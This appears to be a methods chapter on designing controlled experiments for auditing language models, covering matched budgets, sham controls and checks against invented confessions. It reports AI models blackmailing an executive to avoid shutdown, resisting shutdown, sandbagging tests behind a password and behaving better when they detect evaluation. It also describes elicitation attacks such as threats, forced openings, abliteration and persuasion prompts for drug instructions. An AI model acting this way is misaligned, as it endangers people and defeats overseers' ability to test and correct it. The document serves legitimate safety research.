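Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 questions. For half of them, the model reveals a secret 2% of the time, and for the other half, 30% of the time. The experimenter asks each question five times and keeps those that never led the model to reveal the secret. About 452 questions of the first kind will remain, along with 84 of the second kind that passed by chance. The recorded disclosure rate for these questions is 0%, but if the experimenter asks them again in the same way, the average rate will be about 6.4%. A useless method tested on them would therefore seem to have raised disclosure from 0% to 6.4%.

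Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results selected for being extreme are partly due to luck, so they tend to be less extreme when measured again. The remedy is to use the screening replies only to choose questions, then draw new replies for both arms. Casademunt and colleagues chose their censored questions for low accuracy over five replies, then drew ten new replies per question for the baseline.

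Selecting the best prompt can also directly inflate the method's score. The best score among ten prompts is partly luck, so the winning prompt needs a second test on new questions, as Cywiński and colleagues did with their best forced opening.

### Longer answers

A method can raise the number of facts disclosed just by making the model write more, because a 600-word answer has more room for facts than a 200-word one. One of the most successful methods in the censored-model study also produced notably longer text than similar methods.

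Cutting all replies to the same length works when both arms produce real answers, but badly when the control mostly produces refusals. Refusals are short because the model is withholding something, so cutting the method's replies to the length of a two-sentence refusal would hide the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It is better to draw more control replies until both arms have the same total number of tokens. If the method produces one 600-token reply and plain replies average 100 tokens, the control gets six.

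The control then has six attempts to the method's one, so no single comparison can match both attempts and tokens. The experimenter can report two comparisons, one with equal attempts and one with equal tokens. If the method does better in both, neither extra attempts nor extra tokens explain its advantage. Judges should count false statements as well as true ones, since longer answers can contain more of both.

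### Matching the rest of the budget

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which attack on a model works best rest on success rates that aren't comparable. It is easy to put more effort into testing with the method than without it. If an auditor using the method can hold a conversation of 30 turns, an auditor without it should also have 30 turns, the same time limit and the same encouragement to find the secret. If the experimenters spent a week refining the method's prompts, they should take similar care over the plain questions.

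When a method has a one-off cost such as fine-tuning, researchers can match the treated and untreated arms by money spent. Cooper estimates that the book study spent about $300 on fine-tuning GPT-4o and at least $11,500 on generating text from it. Nearly all the money went on repeated attempts, so at similar prices an untreated arm with the same budget would get almost the same number of attempts.

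A result found with one number of attempts may not hold with another. When Hayes and colleagues required at least a 50% chance of success, repeated sampling from Pythia 2.8B took about 17 attempts to match the single most likely continuation. Reporting the disclosure rate after 1, 5, 20 and 100 attempts, both with and without the method, lets readers see where the method helps.

### When an unmatched comparison is enough

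Some claims can be supported without a matched control. Ahmed and colleagues randomly varied the wording of their opening request until the model complied. For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which then reproduced 95.8% of the book, and 5,179 with GPT-4.1, which reproduced 4.0%. The researchers decline to rank the models because the settings differed between them and the paper mostly reports the best run for each book. But the number of attempts hardly matters for the claim that Claude had memorised the book, because luck could not plausibly produce nearly all of it.

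An unmatched comparison can also show that the method works better than plain questioning if the mismatch favors plain questioning, for example if the method succeeds more often in one attempt than plain questioning does in 20.

Sometimes the plain disclosure rate is too low for extra attempts to match the method's results. If a question produces no disclosure in 1,000 plain runs, its rate is probably below 0.3%, and 20 plain attempts would produce a disclosure at most about 6% of the time. If a method produces one within 20 attempts 60% of the time on the same question, repetition alone clearly doesn't explain its success.

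## Sham controls: finding which part of the method did the work

If a method reveals more than plain questioning on the same budget, something in it works. But most methods change several things at once. An auditor who answers a refusal with a threat also adds a turn to the conversation, gives the model more text to read and shows that refusing won't end the questioning. Comparing the method with plain questioning measures the combined effect of all these changes.

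To find out what the threat adds, the auditor needs a sham control, such as a threat-free follow-up of the same length at the same point in the conversation. If the disclosure rates with and without the threat are equal, the follow-up works as well without it, and the auditor has no reason to write stronger threats for the next model.

### The censored Qwen models

Casademunt and colleagues made such comparisons in their study of Chinese models that censor political topics, and the results complicate the obvious explanation of why two of their best methods work.

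The main targets were Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions, 80 on each of 12 topics such as Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and Xinjiang. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with 50 for a refusal. The researchers took the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, while limiting the number from any one topic. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90. Because a refusal scored 50, the selection favoured questions that the model answers falsely over questions that it always refuses. The researchers expected that removing the model's tendency to refuse would do very well on a test full of refused questions.

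To build the answer key, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these topics, answer each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the answers into individual claims. The researchers then merged near-duplicates, dropped claims that appeared fewer than three times, and had Gemini 3 Flash check the rest. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about why the police detained the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008, one fact is that he helped draft the manifesto "Charter 08".

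The Qwen models sometimes state these facts unprompted, which is the main evidence that they know them. They can also recognise many of their own falsehoods. The researchers showed Qwen3-32B its earlier answers as if another model had written them and asked whether they were accurate. Its accuracy, averaged over truthful and untruthful answers, was 86%, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1-mini. The corresponding figures for the smaller Qwen model were 83% and 96%. This is good evidence that the models generally know the facts, but it doesn't establish that they know every fact in the key.

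The researchers measured disclosure in two ways, both shown in the table as percentages. The first is the average share of the facts that a single reply contains. The second is the share of the facts that, across ten replies, are stated more often than they are contradicted, so a model can't score well by asserting everything and its opposite.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, one reply | Qwen3-32B, ten replies | Qwen3-VL-8B, one reply | Qwen3-VL-8B, ten replies |
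|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 68.8 | 14.1 | 26.5 |
| System prompt asking for truthful answers | 57.2 | 76.1 | 17.3 | 26.9 |
| Forced opening | 52.3 | 77.4 | 21.5 | 36.7 |
| Model continues the user's next message | 46.6 | 53.6 | 8.6 | 18.4 |
| Continuing a plain text without chat formatting | 53.5 | 85.1 | 29.2 | 60.9 |
| 16 truthful examples before the question | 72.3 | 85.9 | 33.7 | 49.7 |
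| Fine-tuning on honesty data | 55.4 | 77.3 | 52.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for reference | 82.0 | 97.8 | 82.0 | 97.8 |

With the same number of replies in every row, comparison with the untreated row is enough to show that, say, the 16 examples work, but not that they work because they are truthful.

### Truthful examples and unrelated chat

The examples came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Each Qwen model answered all of them, and Gemini 3 Flash filtered out the untruthful answers, which left 533 for the larger model and 479 for the smaller one. Before every test question, the researchers inserted 16 randomly chosen truthful exchanges from the target model itself. The obvious explanation for the gain is that the model continues the pattern of honest answers.

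To test this, the researchers filled the conversation with the model's replies to random chat questions instead of honest examples. Honesty scores still rose notably. They conclude that most of the method's success comes from filling the context and little from the honesty of the examples. They suggest that a model may "forget" its censorship training in a long conversation. But the gain peaked at 16 examples and was smaller at 32, which a simple context-filling explanation doesn't predict either.

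The smaller model's results also count against the honesty explanation, because the examples made the model more forthcoming without making it lie less often. They more than doubled the share of facts in a single reply, but 48% of replies still contained a false claim, compared with 45% without the examples. In the larger model, however, the share of replies with a false claim fell from 37% to 21%.

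Random chat is an imperfect sham because most ordinary chat replies are also honest. If honest examples help, the comparison underestimates their effect. A better test would pair TruthfulQA questions with honest answers in one arm and false answers in the other. The researchers could have used the 284 false answers they discarded from the larger model. False examples might themselves encourage lying, so the experiment would also need a control that uses ordinary prose of the same length, with no questions and answers. If the prose worked as well as the random chat, filling the context would be enough to explain the chat's effect.

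The same 16-example method also worked on three much larger models. In DeepSeek-R1, the share of facts in one reply rose from 15% to 74%, in MiniMax-M2.5 from 25% to 62%, and in Qwen3.5-397B from 25% to 45%. The reported results include no random-chat arm for these models, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the truthful content. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning often included remarks that the user had already asked a wide range of factual questions, which suggests that the type of conversation mattered as well as its length.

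### Honesty data and ordinary fine-tuning

The best fine-tuning data was conversations in which the user asks whether the assistant's previous reply was fully honest, and the assistant answers accurately. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data from Alpaca, a standard collection of everyday instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, but less so.

The researchers tested a variant that kept Alpaca's questions but used new answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model. The benefit disappeared, and honesty scores ended up close to those of the untuned models or below them. Both versions used the same kind of training on the same questions, so the original Alpaca's benefit can't be explained by further training alone wearing away the censorship, and something in the original answers must have helped. The researchers suspect that those answers carried non-Chinese values,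 although the two sets may also differ in style or length.

The method doesn't depend on answers from a Western model. Claude wrote some of the honesty data, but when the researchers had the Qwen models rewrite it, the new versions generally worked better than Claude's.

The evidence that the honesty content mattered is therefore fairly good, but it comes from a small test. The researchers compared the training sets on only the ten development questions, then tested the best one on the other 90. They measured the smaller model's rise from 26% to 73% against an untreated control, but did not run an Alpaca-trained control on the same questions.

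A similar gap affects another method in the study, abliteration, which removes from a model's weights an internal direction associated with refusing. The abliterated Qwen models were public versions that had also been lightly fine-tuned to repair any damage. Ordinary fine-tuning can by itself make these models more truthful, so the right sham control would be a model with the same repair training and the refusal direction left in place.

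### Matching the sham to the ingredient

Each ingredient needs its own sham. The table lists some common cases, with the most likely flaw in each.

| Ingredient | Sham control | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat or promised reward | Neutral follow-up of equal length at the same point | Even a neutral follow-up signals that the auditor expects an answer |
| Specially chosen examples | The same number of random examples, of similar length | Random examples may share the chosen quality |
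| Honesty data in fine-tuning | Equally many ordinary examples with the same training settings | Ordinary answers may carry values or habits that weaken secrecy |
| Opening words that lead towards the secret | Opening of equal length that leads nowhere in particular | Any opening may prevent a refusal |
| Steering vector | Many random directions, each with the same strength at every token | Random directions may be too weak to make a fair comparison |
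| Targeted change to internal states | Random noise of equal size at the same layer | Noise may make the text incoherent |
| Deletion of a suspect sentence | Deletion of a neutral sentence of equal length | The neutral sentence may matter too |

Random noise had very little effect on the censored models, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have lifted the censorship. Casademunt and colleagues note, however, that noise has sometimes made other models reveal hidden behaviour more often.

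### Threats, favours and flattery

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) used matched prompts on a much larger scale. It tested whether social influence makes models comply with requests they would normally refuse, in this case requests for instructions to make controlled drugs. Complying with a request is different from revealing a secret, but both kinds of study have the same problem of identifying which part of the prompt caused the result. The seven persuasion techniques included flattery, favours, appeals to authority and time pressure. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length, tone and context that left out the persuasive element. The study ran 500 conversations for each combination of three models, six substances, seven techniques and two prompt versions, for a total of 126,000.

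The models complied with 35.3% of the control prompts and 51.3% of the persuasive ones. An earlier study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a larger rise, from 33.3% to 72.0%, but it tested an older model, GPT-4o-mini, with easier requests.

| Technique | Control (%) | Persuasive prompt (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Returning a favour | 24 | 31 | 7 |
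| Time pressure | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Authority | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Social proof (others do it too) | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Shared identity | 23 | 45 | 22 |
| Earlier commitment | 47 | 83 | 36 |

The control rates range from 19% to 57%, even though the models and substances were the same throughout. The wording and format around a request can therefore matter more than the persuasive element. Time pressure adds nine points over its own control, but it would appear to add 28 if compared with the overall control rate of 35%. Much of that apparent gain comes from the rest of the prompt. In the published example, both versions share an unusual format.

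The result also depends on how closely each control matches its technique. In the published example of the favour, both versions offer the model the same material, and the persuasive version adds only the claim that the user put more effort into preparing it. The seven-point difference measures the effect of that claim rather than the favour itself, so it may understate the effect of favours.

The commitment prompts have the opposite problem. In the published example, the model answers an easier related question before receiving the real request, while the control contains only the real request. The persuasive version therefore adds both a commitment and a longer conversation. Since unrelated chat made the censored Qwen models answer more freely, some of the 36 points could come from the extra exchange. A control in which the model first answers an unrelated question would separate the effect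 of the commitment from that of the extra exchange.

### Random directions as shams for steering

Steering is a white-box method that pushes a model's internal states in a chosen direction as it writes. Researchers usually find the direction by comparing the model's states on two contrasting sets of text, such as honest and dishonest answers. The natural sham is an equally strong push in a random direction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives the random push the same size as the real one at each position in the text.

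Steering a model in a random direction often does nothing. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls how readily models refuse by rotating their internal states within a plane. Rotating the states within a plane defined by two random directions had little or no effect on five of the six models. This is good evidence that the method depends on the chosen direction.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions rarely worked with the plain method. But when the strength of the steering varied with the context, random directions and even single neurons were competitive with the carefully chosen directions on six of 11 tasks. On those tasks, most of the effect seems to come from varying the strength. Testing random directions only with the plain method would not have revealed this.

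The choice of sham matters even more when researchers use steering to find out how a model behaves if it doesn't suspect a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, and that the model sometimes gave more misaligned responses. This suggests that the model had behaved better because it noticed the test. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about a later model, includes another possibility. The model may use its suspicion of a test to recognise attempts at misuse, in which case the steering would also remove a safeguard that works in real use.

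A team at the AI Security Institute repeated the steering experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The test measures how often it blackmails him. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that some of the sham controls worked as well as the real treatment. One came from a pair of sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf. Steering the model towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, while steering it towards "top shelf" led to no blackmail and many remarks about being in a test.

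If the summary is accurate, a direction with an irrelevant meaning can still affect the model. Random directions may also be too easy to beat. A model's internal states have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction will usually line up poorly with anything the model uses. The difference between the model's internal states on two real sentences is more likely to line up with something, even if nobody intended it.

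A single sham direction is not enough. An experimenter can make 19 sham directions from unrelated sentence pairs, apply each at the same strength as the intended direction, and rank all 20 by the size of their effect. If the intended direction were no different in kind from the shams, it would have the largest effect only one time in 20. If it ranked somewhere in the middle, there would be no evidence that its intended meaning caused the effect, however large the effect was compared with no steering.

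### Deleting a sentence from the prompt

Experimenters can also test which part of a prompt produced the result by removing one part at a time. Thomson's Prism, a system of AI agents, automates this. One agent proposes hypotheses, another finds the text to change, a third runs the variants and a fourth compares the transcripts.

In a demonstration, Prism investigated the same blackmail scenario with GPT-4.1. The standard prompt encourages the model to work independently and not to wait for confirmation. The agents ran the scenario 40 times with each of three prompts: the original, one with the two passages about independence deleted, and one with neutral passages of the same length in their place, which Prism called a placebo. The scenario's built-in scorer reported blackmail in 72.5% of runs with the original prompt, 57.5% with the deletion and 55.0% with the placebo.

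Both altered prompts lack the ingredient being tested, which is the encouragement to act independently. If that encouragement increases blackmail, both should score below the original, as they did. So the placebo having the same effect as the treatment doesn't show that the content of the deleted passages is irrelevant. Prism planned to treat any change in the placebo arm as a sign that merely disturbing the prompt was responsible, which made that conclusion easy to draw.

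The neutral text controls for the length of the prompt but not for the effect of editing it. To control for editing, the experimenter needs a version that keeps the encouragement and replaces a neutral sentence elsewhere. If this also lowered the rate to about 55%, any edit would have the same effect. If the rate stayed near 72%, the difference would be due to the encouragement.

With 40 runs per version, the difference may also be due to chance. The 95% interval for the 17.5-point gap between the original and the neutral text runs from about −3 to 38 points. On a broader measure, which counted any use of the affair as leverage in the model's emails, the rates were almost the same, at 85% with the original, 88% after the deletion and 90% with the neutral text.

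In another of Prism's experiments, removing an instruction to consider the model's own goals seemed to reduce Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to being shut down from 88% to 55%. The effect nearly disappeared in a new test with 60 runs per version and a more reliable classifier, where the rates were 78% with the instruction, 75% without it and 85% with a neutral version. The neutral version differed more from the original than the deletion did, which shows how much two versions can differ by chance.

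Prism's agents also identified a risk that the software won't find the exact text it should replace and will leave the prompt unchanged without reporting an error. The "treated" model then receives the original prompt, so the experiment shows no effect. Checking that each version of the prompt contains the intended text takes a few seconds and rules this out.

### Separating pressure from repetition

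When a method has two suspected ingredients, a two-by-two design tests each one with and without the other. Suppose an auditor threatens a model after every refusal, up to five times in a conversation, and wants to know whether the threats or the persistence makes the model reveal what it knows. The experiment needs four arms of 200 conversations each. The neutral follow-ups that replace the threats are the same length as the threats. The following numbers are invented.

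| | One follow-up | Five follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 disclosures (4%) | 36 disclosures (18%) |
| Threatening | 12 disclosures (6%) | 90 disclosures (45%) |

The full method beats a single neutral follow-up by 41 points. Adding a threat to a single follow-up is worth only two points, and repeating the neutral follow-up is worth 14. The remaining 25 points appear only when the auditor combines threats with repetition. Statisticians call this an interaction, and calculate it as the effect of threats with five follow-ups minus their effect with one:

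interaction = (45 − 18) − (6 − 4) = 25 points

With 200 conversations per arm, the 95% interval is about 15 to 35 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Some interaction would appear even if the threats had no cumulative effect. If each neutral follow-up had an independent 4% chance of success and each threat a 6% chance, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 18.5% for neutral follow-ups and 26.6% for threats. The gap would grow from two percentage points to about eight from repetition alone. In the example it grows to 27, so the later threats must work better than the first one did.

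There is no single correct way to divide the 41 points between the ingredients, because removing the threats from the full method would lose 27 points and removing the repetition would lose 39, for a total of 66. The results can still help an auditor decide whether to use threats, which add almost nothing when the auditor can send only one follow-up but a lot when the auditor can send five.

Prism's results suggest an interaction of this kind. In two batches of runs, deleting the encouragement to act independently lowered the built-in blackmail score by 25 and 15 points. Deleting the instruction about the model's goals lowered it by five. When the agents deleted all of this text together, the score fell by 52 points, from 78% to 26%, which is more than the separate reductions combined. This is only suggestive, because the batches were small and the combined test had no neutral-text arm. The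 fall also came mostly from a change in tactics, since the built-in scorer counts only threats sent to the executive himself and GPT-4.1 had begun to apply pressure through his colleagues instead. By the broader measure, its use of the affair as leverage fell only from 96% to 90%.

Each extra ingredient doubles the number of arms in a full design, so three ingredients need eight arms and ten need 1,024. A smaller design compares the complete method with versions that each lack one ingredient, which takes 11 arms for ten ingredients. This design can mislead when ingredients substitute for each other. For example, the plain-text method in the censored-model study both drops the chat formatting and asks for the words of an unbiased speaker. If either change is enough by itself, removing one at a time would make no difference, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

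## Checking that the answer came from the target model and is not invented

A sham control can show that a method such as threatening the model raises the rate at which it names its secret, but not that the answer came from the model's hidden knowledge. The auditor's question may have contained the answer, a tool for reading internal states may have filled it in from its own knowledge, or the model may have made up a confession that happened to be right. All of these match the answer key as well as a real disclosure does. To rule them out, the auditor needs comparisons that remove the secret and keep everything else the same.

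### Questions that contain the answer

Language models are suggestible, meaning that they can take up false or misleading information from a prompt. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024), which borrows the term from psychology, gives an example in which Google's Bard chatbot replaced its first answer with a wrong one after the user explained why the first was unconvincing. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) cites earlier research in which asking "Are you sure?", without giving an argument, often made a model change its answer. This may be because the question implies a mistake, since a user who agreed would be unlikely to ask again.

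Interrogation prompts can be far more leading than that. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detecting sabotage and deception, includes a prompt that tells the model the researcher already knows it has a hidden goal and only wants to learn how it hides that goal. Another prompt treats deflecting a question as a sign that the model is hiding something. Such pressure may well work on a model that has a secret, but it also leaves a model that has no secret with very few ways to appear innocent.

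Small changes in wording can matter too. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put a list of yes/no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, which had no planted secret. The model said yes when asked if it had a hidden objective and no when asked if it had a secret objective. An auditor who asked only the first question would have recorded a confession. The published table gives one answer per question, so chance may explain some of the difference between the two answers.

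Open questions reveal less of the answer to the model than yes-or-no questions do. If an auditor asks a model for its secret word and it says "gold", the word came from the model. If the auditor asks whether the word is "gold", a yes is evidence only if the model says no to decoys such as "silver" and "moon". Cooney and colleagues use similar decoys when testing models that hide the user's gender. They also ask the models whether they know the user's age or hair colour.

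*Spilling the Beans* uses a balanced test to detect a model that always says its answer was false. For each of 400 factual questions, the researchers wrote two versions of the model's first answer, one true and one false, and asked the model after each whether the answer was true. A model that always said "false" would be right half the time, while the model they had trained to admit false answers was right 96% of the time.

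### Tools that answer from their own knowledge

Some white-box tools use a second language model, here called the describer, to put the target's internal states into words. Suppose the target reads a sentence about the United States. The auditor copies the target's internal states into the describer and asks for the country's currency. If the describer answers "dollar", it may have found the currency in those states, or it may have found only the country there and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

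*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the internal states. The test used about 3,600 questions in six categories, such as countries' currencies, athletes' sports and the makers of products. The describer, which had been trained to answer questions about internal states, received the target's states and the question. In the text-only arm, an ordinary copy of the same model received the question and the text that the target had read. The target was also a copy of that model. The scores below are the share of correct answers, averaged over the six categories.

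| What answered the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained describer, with internal states | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained describer, with internal states | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model, with text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The untrained describer did worst, even though the researchers tried inserting the target's state at each of the describer's layers and counted a success if any of the resulting answers was right.

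Results on individual topics differed from the averages. With Llama, the trained describer beat the text-only model on athletes' sports (84% to 76%) but lost on the countries that dishes come from (45% to 58%), so the internal states may have helped on some topics. But if a model can pass a test equally well without them, passing it is poor evidence that the describer learned anything about the target beyond what it had read.

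A describer could do well on these questions by working out what text the target had read and then answering from memory. To see whether the states contain enough information for that, Li and colleagues ran an inversion test, in which they trained another model to reconstruct the text from the states. With the states from every token, the reconstructions were almost word for word. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama that saw no internal states, and its average score was again 0.64.

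Reconstructions from the state of only one token kept the structure of the sentence but lost details. For example, a release date of May 2, 2003 became September 23, 2003. The best average score fell to about 0.31. The inversion test shows that describers could work by recovering the text, but it doesn't prove that they do.

### When the two models know different things

To test whether a description draws on the target's knowledge or the describer's, researchers need a target trained on information the describer lacks. Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of fictional people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. In the first version of the biographies, these details fit the stereotype of the person's name, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. The second version shuffled the details among the people. The third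 used made-up names and details, such as a man from "Veloria" who plays "zephyrball".

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama, averaged over the six details.

| Biographies | Text only | Untrained describer | Trained describer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Shuffled | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Made up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the stereotyped biographies, the trained describer appears to do twice as well as the text-only model. Part of that gap is probably because the text-only model gave wordier answers, which the researchers cut off after 20 tokens. Shuffling the details removed nearly all of the trained describer's success. When it read a target trained on shuffled biographies, its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned.

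The untrained describer's 12% came mostly from sports and board games, where there are only a few popular answers and repeated guessing often finds the right one. Every method scored zero on made-up details, which no model could guess, even though the target had learned them.

The researchers then taught a describer a set of made-up biographies and had it read a target that had never seen them. A describer that reported only what the target knew would have scored zero. This one averaged 27%, slightly more than the 24% it scored when reading a target that had learned such biographies, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference. Guessing may explain part of both scores, because each detail had at most ten possible values in this version.

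These were small models, and better training may produce better describers. *Activation Oracles* reran the shuffled test with describers trained on about a million varied examples. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to 14%, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. Stereotypes are little help with shuffled details, so some of the correct answers must have come from the target model. But the open targets answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the biographies when asked directly, so the describers recovered only a small part of what the targets knew. The describers also answered even when unsure, often wrongly, so a single fluent description of a secret is a lead for the auditor to check.

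*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes descriptions easier to check by splitting the work between two models. The first turns the target's internal state into text without seeing any question, and the second answers questions from that text alone. An auditor can then see whether an answer was in the text or came from the second model. The method recovered the general meaning of a passage up to 17 percentage points more often than the best competing method, and specific details up to nine points more often. However, it aims to reconstruct what the target has just read, which an auditor usually has already, so these results don't show that it would find a secret that training put into the model's weights.

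An auditor using any describer should include two controls, one where the describer sees only the text and one where it also reads internal states from a model that lacks the secret, like the untuned model in the secret-word study. Swapping secrets is a stricter check. A describer that reports "gold" when it reads the "gold" model should report "moon" when it reads the "moon" model on the same prompt. If it still reports "gold", it is guessing.

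### Confessions from models with no secret

The target itself can invent an answer. None of the checks on the auditor's tools will catch this, but asking a no-secret model the same questions can expose it.

Cooney and colleagues compared the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For 11 questions in the published table, the true answer for the trained version was yes. It said yes to three, while the ordinary Llama, which had no such objective, said yes to four. Both models claimed to have a hidden objective. If the auditors had questioned only the trained version, they could have reported its claim as a successful disclosure.

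The trained version's eight false denials are also hard to interpret. Cooney and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.3 70B has limited insight into its own objectives, so the model may have been unable, rather than unwilling, to report the objective.

The rate of false confessions varies widely between models. Cooney and colleagues asked about four traits that none of the tested models had learned, such as making up citations or self-promotion, with 40 questions per trait. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5 to 20% of them, and two Qwen models on 0 to 2.5%. On 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests, Llama 3.3 70B made three false confessions, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B made six, and Gemma 3 27B and two open OpenAI models made none. Comparing a Llama model's confession with the answers of a no-secret model from a different family could therefore make the confession look far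 more convincing than it is.

The untuned original is the easiest no-secret model to obtain, but it hasn't been through the target's fine-tuning. A model given the same training without the secret is a closer match. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) uses such a control for models that follow a hidden rule. The control was trained on the same inputs and output format, but its answers agree with the rule no more often than chance.

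For the gender experiment, a matched control model could be trained on the same questions and the same 150 refusals, but with half the answers suited to women and half to men. The refusals should stay in because training a model to deny something may itself change how it reacts to pressure.

### How much a confession is worth

Suppose models with a secret confess in 60% of runs under some method, and models without one confess in 30%. A confession is then twice as likely if the model has a secret, and statisticians call this a likelihood ratio of 2. The ratio tells the auditor how far to move from an earlier estimate:

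odds after the confession = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the auditor thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a secret, the odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. The confession doubles the odds to 0.5, which is a probability of one in three. Among 100 such models, 12 of the 20 with a secret confess, and so do 24 of the 80 without one, so 12 of the 36 confessions come from a model with a secret.

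Lowering the false-confession rate helps far more than raising the true-confession rate. If every model with a secret confessed, the ratio would rise only to 3.3 and the probability to 45%. If models without a secret confessed in 2.5% of runs instead of 30%, the ratio would be 24 and the probability 86%.

However, showing that the rate is so low takes many runs. An auditor who sees no false confessions in 40 independent runs can rule out only rates above about 7%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were 7%, a confession would raise the probability to about 68%.

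A confession can be much stronger evidence when its content is specific. A no-secret model may often confess to some hidden objective but rarely to the particular one the auditor is looking for. If it names that objective in 1% of runs and the target names it in 30%, the ratio is 30, even though the target fails to name it in most runs. The exception is a secret that no-secret models readily invent, such as self-promotion.

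### Innocent models in the sandbagging games

False positives also mislead auditors who rely on a model's performance instead of its confessions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team prepare five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities in tests. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made them. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three models were benign.

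In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It gave each of the three benign models more than a 90% chance of sandbagging, and gave Cedar only a 25% chance.

One of the benign models, Yew, was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team expected more from a larger model, so it became suspicious when Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed.

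The blue team mainly tried different system prompts, expecting a sandbagger's scores to rise much more than a benign model's. But benign models also improved, sometimes after apparently unrelated prompts. Different models responded to different prompts, so the reference model's behavior was a poor predictor of how other benign models would behave. The blue team also tried to make the models incriminate themselves. Later analysis found that the sandbaggers did so no more often than the benign models, a likelihood ratio of about 1 or less, so self-incrimination was useless as evidence of sandbagging.

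In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune each model on a correct answer to a test question. Cedar's scores rose sharply after a single example, and the team raised its estimate for Cedar to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. One benign model remained under suspicion because it gained ten points on a set of science questions. The team also ran out of time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the hacking challenges.

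The game was harsher than most audits because the red team had given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the blue team flagged none of the three benign ones. The blue team also got credit for catching a sandbagger only if it estimated at least a 90% chance that the model was sandbagging, so it probably overstated its confidence. With one blue team and ten models, the study is too small to establish a general false-positive rate, but it shows that experienced auditors can build a detailed case against a model that is hiding nothing.

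### Secrets with no answer key

In all these experiments, someone knew the correct answer. An auditor of a commercial model usually has neither the answer nor a matched model without the secret for comparison. Richard Weiss had neither in late 2025 when he asked Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, for its system message. The output sometimes included a section called "soul_overview", which appeared to describe the model's values and character.

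Weiss first considered that the model might have invented the text, since earlier Claude models had made up parts of their system messages. In an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Weiss says he regenerated the response ten times and the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025), he argued that the text was too stable to be made up and too imperfect to be copied from the model's prompt. He concluded that the model had learned it in training.

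Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document that the company had used to train Claude. In January 2026, Anthropic published the full document, which it calls a constitution. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times as long as the model's published system prompt.

Agreement between samples was reasonable evidence here because the text was long and specific. A model sampled ten times at an ordinary temperature will not invent nearly the same long document each time. At a temperature near 0, though, almost any output will repeat, so an auditor should check the sampling settings before treating agreement as evidence.

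Even at ordinary sampling temperatures, agreement between runs shows only that the model is very likely to give that answer. If a model gives the same invented answer in 90% of runs, ten runs will all give it about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

Repeated confessions from one model are not independent evidence, because the runs share the same weights and often the same leading question. Whatever caused a false confession in one run will probably cause it in the others. Their likelihood ratios therefore can't be multiplied, as they could be for independent confessions, where five ratios of 2 would give a combined ratio of 32. Asking in several different ways helps rule out a confession caused by the wording, but not one caused by a false belief that the model learned from its training data.

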